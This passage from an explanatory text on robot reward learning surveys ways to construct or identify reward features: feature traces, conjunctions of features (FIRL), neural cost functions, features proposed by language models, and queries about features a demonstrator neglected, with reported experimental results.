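People can also teach a feature without writing it as a formula. Rating how strongly it is present in many states is laborious, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use feature traces instead. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away. The robot assumes that the feature's value never rises along the way. A trace of 20 states therefore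 provides 190 comparisons between pairs of states, and the robot fits a function of its raw state to them. It then adds this function to its feature list and learns the weights from demonstrations or corrections as usual.

On a physical robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. When the robot already had some of the features, learning the missing one from traces gave a reward that generalised better than one from a neural network trained on the raw state and the known features. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still usually did better, but the results were less clear for features taught by novices. The novices had to teach a simulated arm online because of the pandemic, which made their traces worse.

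The person has to know which feature is missing and demonstrate it from several directions. This is easy for distance from an object and harder for something like slowing down near objects. The comparisons also give only the order of the states, not the spacing between them. A driver could teach the pedestrian feature by driving from a crowded street to an empty one, but this might not show whether ten pedestrians are ten times as bad as one.

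### Combining simpler features

Earlier researchers tried to build features without asking anyone. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large collection of simple component features and join the relevant ones with "and" to form new features. Suppose a driver avoids a shopping street only during the day, when pedestrians crowd it. A single feature for "shopping street and daytime" can express this preference. A weighted sum of the two separate features can't, because lowering the reward for the combination would also lower it for at least one component alone.

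A rule can require, forbid or ignore each component, so 20 yes-or-no components allow about 3.5 billion conjunctions. The algorithm, called FIRL, builds only those that help explain the demonstrations. It returns the reward and the features, which a designer can read and use in any new environment where the components are defined.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts, a lawful driver and an "outlaw" that avoided speeding near police cars. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method and with maximum margin planning (MMP), which learns weights on the components. MMPBoost extends MMP by training classifiers to tell the expert's path from the current best path and using those classifiers as new features.

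| Method | Mispredictions, lawful expert | Mispredictions, outlaw expert | Average speed when imitating the lawful expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | 22.9% | 24.2% | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 24.8% | 2.41 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 26.7% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 39.3% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.05 |

The lawful expert's average speed was 2.41. When MMPBoost started with one relevant speed feature, it matched this average exactly, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoided. When it started without that feature, it did about as badly as MMP because it could not ignore the many irrelevant components. Adding features therefore doesn't remove the need to select among them.

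Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also combines components with "and", but it infers the useful combinations with Bayesian statistics. In both methods a person still has to supply the components. Bobu and colleagues add that FIRL isn't suitable for continuous states and works only if conjunctions of the components can express the reward.

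### Replacing the list with a neural network

A neural network can learn a reward directly from the robot's state, without a list of features. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) extended maximum entropy IRL in this way. Maximum entropy IRL needs an average over all trajectories, which is too hard to compute for a real robot, so the method estimates it from samples. It alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy, and the improved policy supplies new samples where the current reward is high.

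A robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. With a cost function the researchers wrote by hand for the dish task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With a learned neural network cost function, it placed the plate correctly every time.

In the pouring task, the robot never succeeded with a simpler cost that lacked the neural network's hidden layers. With the neural network cost, it succeeded on 84.7% of attempts when it kept updating the cost while practising with the target cup in a new position, but on only 34% when it trained a policy from scratch on a cost it had already learned. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and point out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. Discarding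 the cost is reasonable if the goal is to pour almonds, but it means giving up on learning what the demonstrator values.

An L1 penalty is also less useful when the reward is a neural network. Setting a weight to zero in a linear reward removes a named feature, but the networks in the simulated experiments had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, none of which corresponds to something a person could name. Finn and colleagues found that L1 and squared penalties are often insufficient for neural network costs because different parameters can have very different effects. They instead penalised sudden changes in the cost over time and increases in the cost during a demonstration.

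The network can also learn proxies, because many functions of the raw state fit a small number of demonstrations equally well. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that sees someone keep a cup away from a laptop and concludes that the person likes curved paths.

### Features proposed by language models

A language model can suggest which differences between trajectories are likely to matter to people. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these suggestions to add features one at a time. The robot first computes the best trajectory under its current reward. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives this trajectory, a human demonstration and a description of the task. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. Maximum entropy IRL then refits all the weights, and the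 process repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

The researchers tested the learned rewards after moving the goal, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best. The scores were between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small gridworlds and 0.90 for a simulated arm that had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. Peng and colleagues describe the method as working without human input, but its stopping rule in the simulations compared trajectories on the true features. They acknowledge that in practice a person would ideally make this judgement. The equal-features test could replace part of that judgement because it doesn't require knowing the missing feature.

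A single comparison may not reveal the missing feature. In the ten-route example, all five slow routes are tied for best under the slowness-only reward. If the learner picks one of them at random and compares it with one of the driver's trips, there is only a 27% chance that one keeps clear of pedestrians and the other doesn't. The language model's input should therefore include many pairs, or pairs chosen because the current reward explains them badly. A more capable model would probably name features more reliably, but it would still need data that contain some information about the pedestrians.

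Other methods use language models to remove features or to write the entire reward. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model takes a demonstration and an instruction and marks which parts of the robot's state are relevant. Training then makes the reward insensitive to the rest. Giving the instruction to the reward network wasn't enough, because the network could still overfit to accidental correlations. An L1 penalty also discards features, but it chooses them by how well the remaining features fit the data, while the language model can use the meaning of the instruction. If a driver says to avoid crowds, the language model can discard slowness even if slowness predicts the driver's routes well.

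*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write and revise a reward function as code, in an evolutionary search guided by expert trajectories. In tests on simulated robots, gridworld tasks with instructions and Android phone control, it produced accurate rewards and strong policies. Code can express far more than a weighted sum, and unlike a neural network it remains readable. But it can still contain a proxy. If a line of code rewards slow routes, a reader can't tell from it that the driver was avoiding pedestrians.

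### Listed features that the demonstrator neglected

Sometimes the relevant feature is already on the list but the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues addressed this problem in May 2026, using their model in which each feature has its own attention βᵢ:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

If the driver with weights of −0.5 on slowness and 2 on keeping clear doesn't think about speed on the recorded trips, 72.8% of those trips are slow, exactly the same share as for a driver who doesn't care about speed. The robot can't tell from the trips whether the driver cares about speed, so it has to ask.

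To decide what to ask about, the robot applies the variance test from the previous section to every possible set of neglected features. There are 16 such sets for four features and 256 for eight. For each set, the robot calculates how likely the observed variances would be if the demonstrator had neglected exactly those features. The calculation treats the features' variances as independent, which is doubtful for features as closely related as slowness and keeping clear.

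The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It fits one set of weights θ to all the demonstrations. It assumes low attention to the neglected features and high attention to the others in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones.

This distinction changes the fitted weights in the ten-route example. If the driver concentrates only on speed for a second batch of trips, 37.8% of those trips are slow. A learner that models the driver's attention correctly in each batch recovers the true weights of −0.5 and 2. If it pools equal numbers of trips from both batches and treats them alike, it gets −0.24 and 0.78, because the driver appears to care much less about pedestrians.

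Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The relevant features were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five targeted ones. When the demonstrators neglected one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about random features did in all four cases. It still did better when they neglected two, though by varying amounts. It also worked after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and had a language model filter them out.

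In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. They knew all four objectives, and whenever the robot named a feature, it named the correct one.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in normalised reward | Workload (out of 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
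| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to a significantly better reward than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the gain was small. The differences in workload and preference weren't significant. Most of the gain came from the separate attention values. Without them, the demonstrations given after the robot named a feature also made the reward worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But unless the robot has asked people to focus on one feature, it has no good reason to assume that they did.

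People also interpreted the request differently. Some kept the arm as far from the laptop as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. The standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 when the robot named the laptop, and from 0.022 to 0.099 when it named the person. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, this larger spread could look like inattention to the feature they were concentrating on.

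### Asking for preferences instead of demonstrations

Someone who found a feature hard to demonstrate may struggle again when asked to repeat it. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two trajectories a person prefers. The probability of choosing trajectory A is exp(R_A)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the trajectories' rewards, calculated using only the features the person attends to.

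Before asking any questions, the robot adjusts its belief about the weights. It keeps information from the demonstrations only for the features people attended to. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero. This assumption is stronger when more of ten separate queries to the model return that label. It is equivalent to a squared penalty whose strength for each feature depends on what the feature means rather than how well it fits. The robot then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. The questions tend to concern the neglected features because the robot is most uncertain about those.

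In simulation, the adjusted belief improved the recovered reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard preference learning. These averages cover 20 combinations of task and neglected features, and the largest improvement was 30.8%. Telling simulated people to attend only to the neglected features helped at first. But when only one feature was neglected, the recovered reward got worse with more questions, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

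Another 12 people each answered ten questions per task. The adjusted belief and an explanation naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. Physical demand was much lower than for the people who gave demonstrations in the May study (3.8 compared with 31.7), but overall workload didn't differ significantly. The robot always had the correct diagnosis of which feature was neglected, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if the diagnosis were wrong.

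A few questions are enough only when the answers are fairly predictable. The driver with a weight of −0.5 on slowness would choose the faster of two otherwise identical routes 62% of the time. The estimated weight would be two standard errors from zero after about 68 such answers.

### Unattended and unlisted features

The May and October methods both assume that the relevant features are already among the candidates. They can determine whether a driver cares about speed if speed is a candidate, but they can't identify pedestrians as relevant if no candidate feature involves them.

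Targeted questions can even reinforce a proxy. Suppose the original driver, who doesn't care about speed, is asked for trips that focus on speed, and the slowness-only learner is fitted to them. If the driver ignores everything else, half of those trips are slow and the fitted weight correctly falls from 0.99 to zero. But a real driver would probably keep avoiding pedestrians. The share of slow trips would then stay at 72.8%, which would seem to confirm the mistaken weight. It would be safer to ask first whether speed matters, which Merker and colleagues suggest as an extension. An honest "no" would remove the proxy, although the learner would still have to find the missing feature.

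A listed feature can also be an imprecise version of the one people care about. In the October work, Merker and colleagues measured a robot's distance from a stove as the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the robot could pass close to the stove's edge and still appear to be a safe distance away. Asking more questions about this feature would refine its weight but would not correct the measurement.

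The equal-features test can help distinguish a listed feature that the demonstrator neglected from a relevant feature that is missing from the list. Demonstrations pass the test in the first case but usually fail it in the second. A robot with enough comparable trajectories could therefore run the test first, then look for a new feature if the demonstrations fail or ask about its existing features if they pass.
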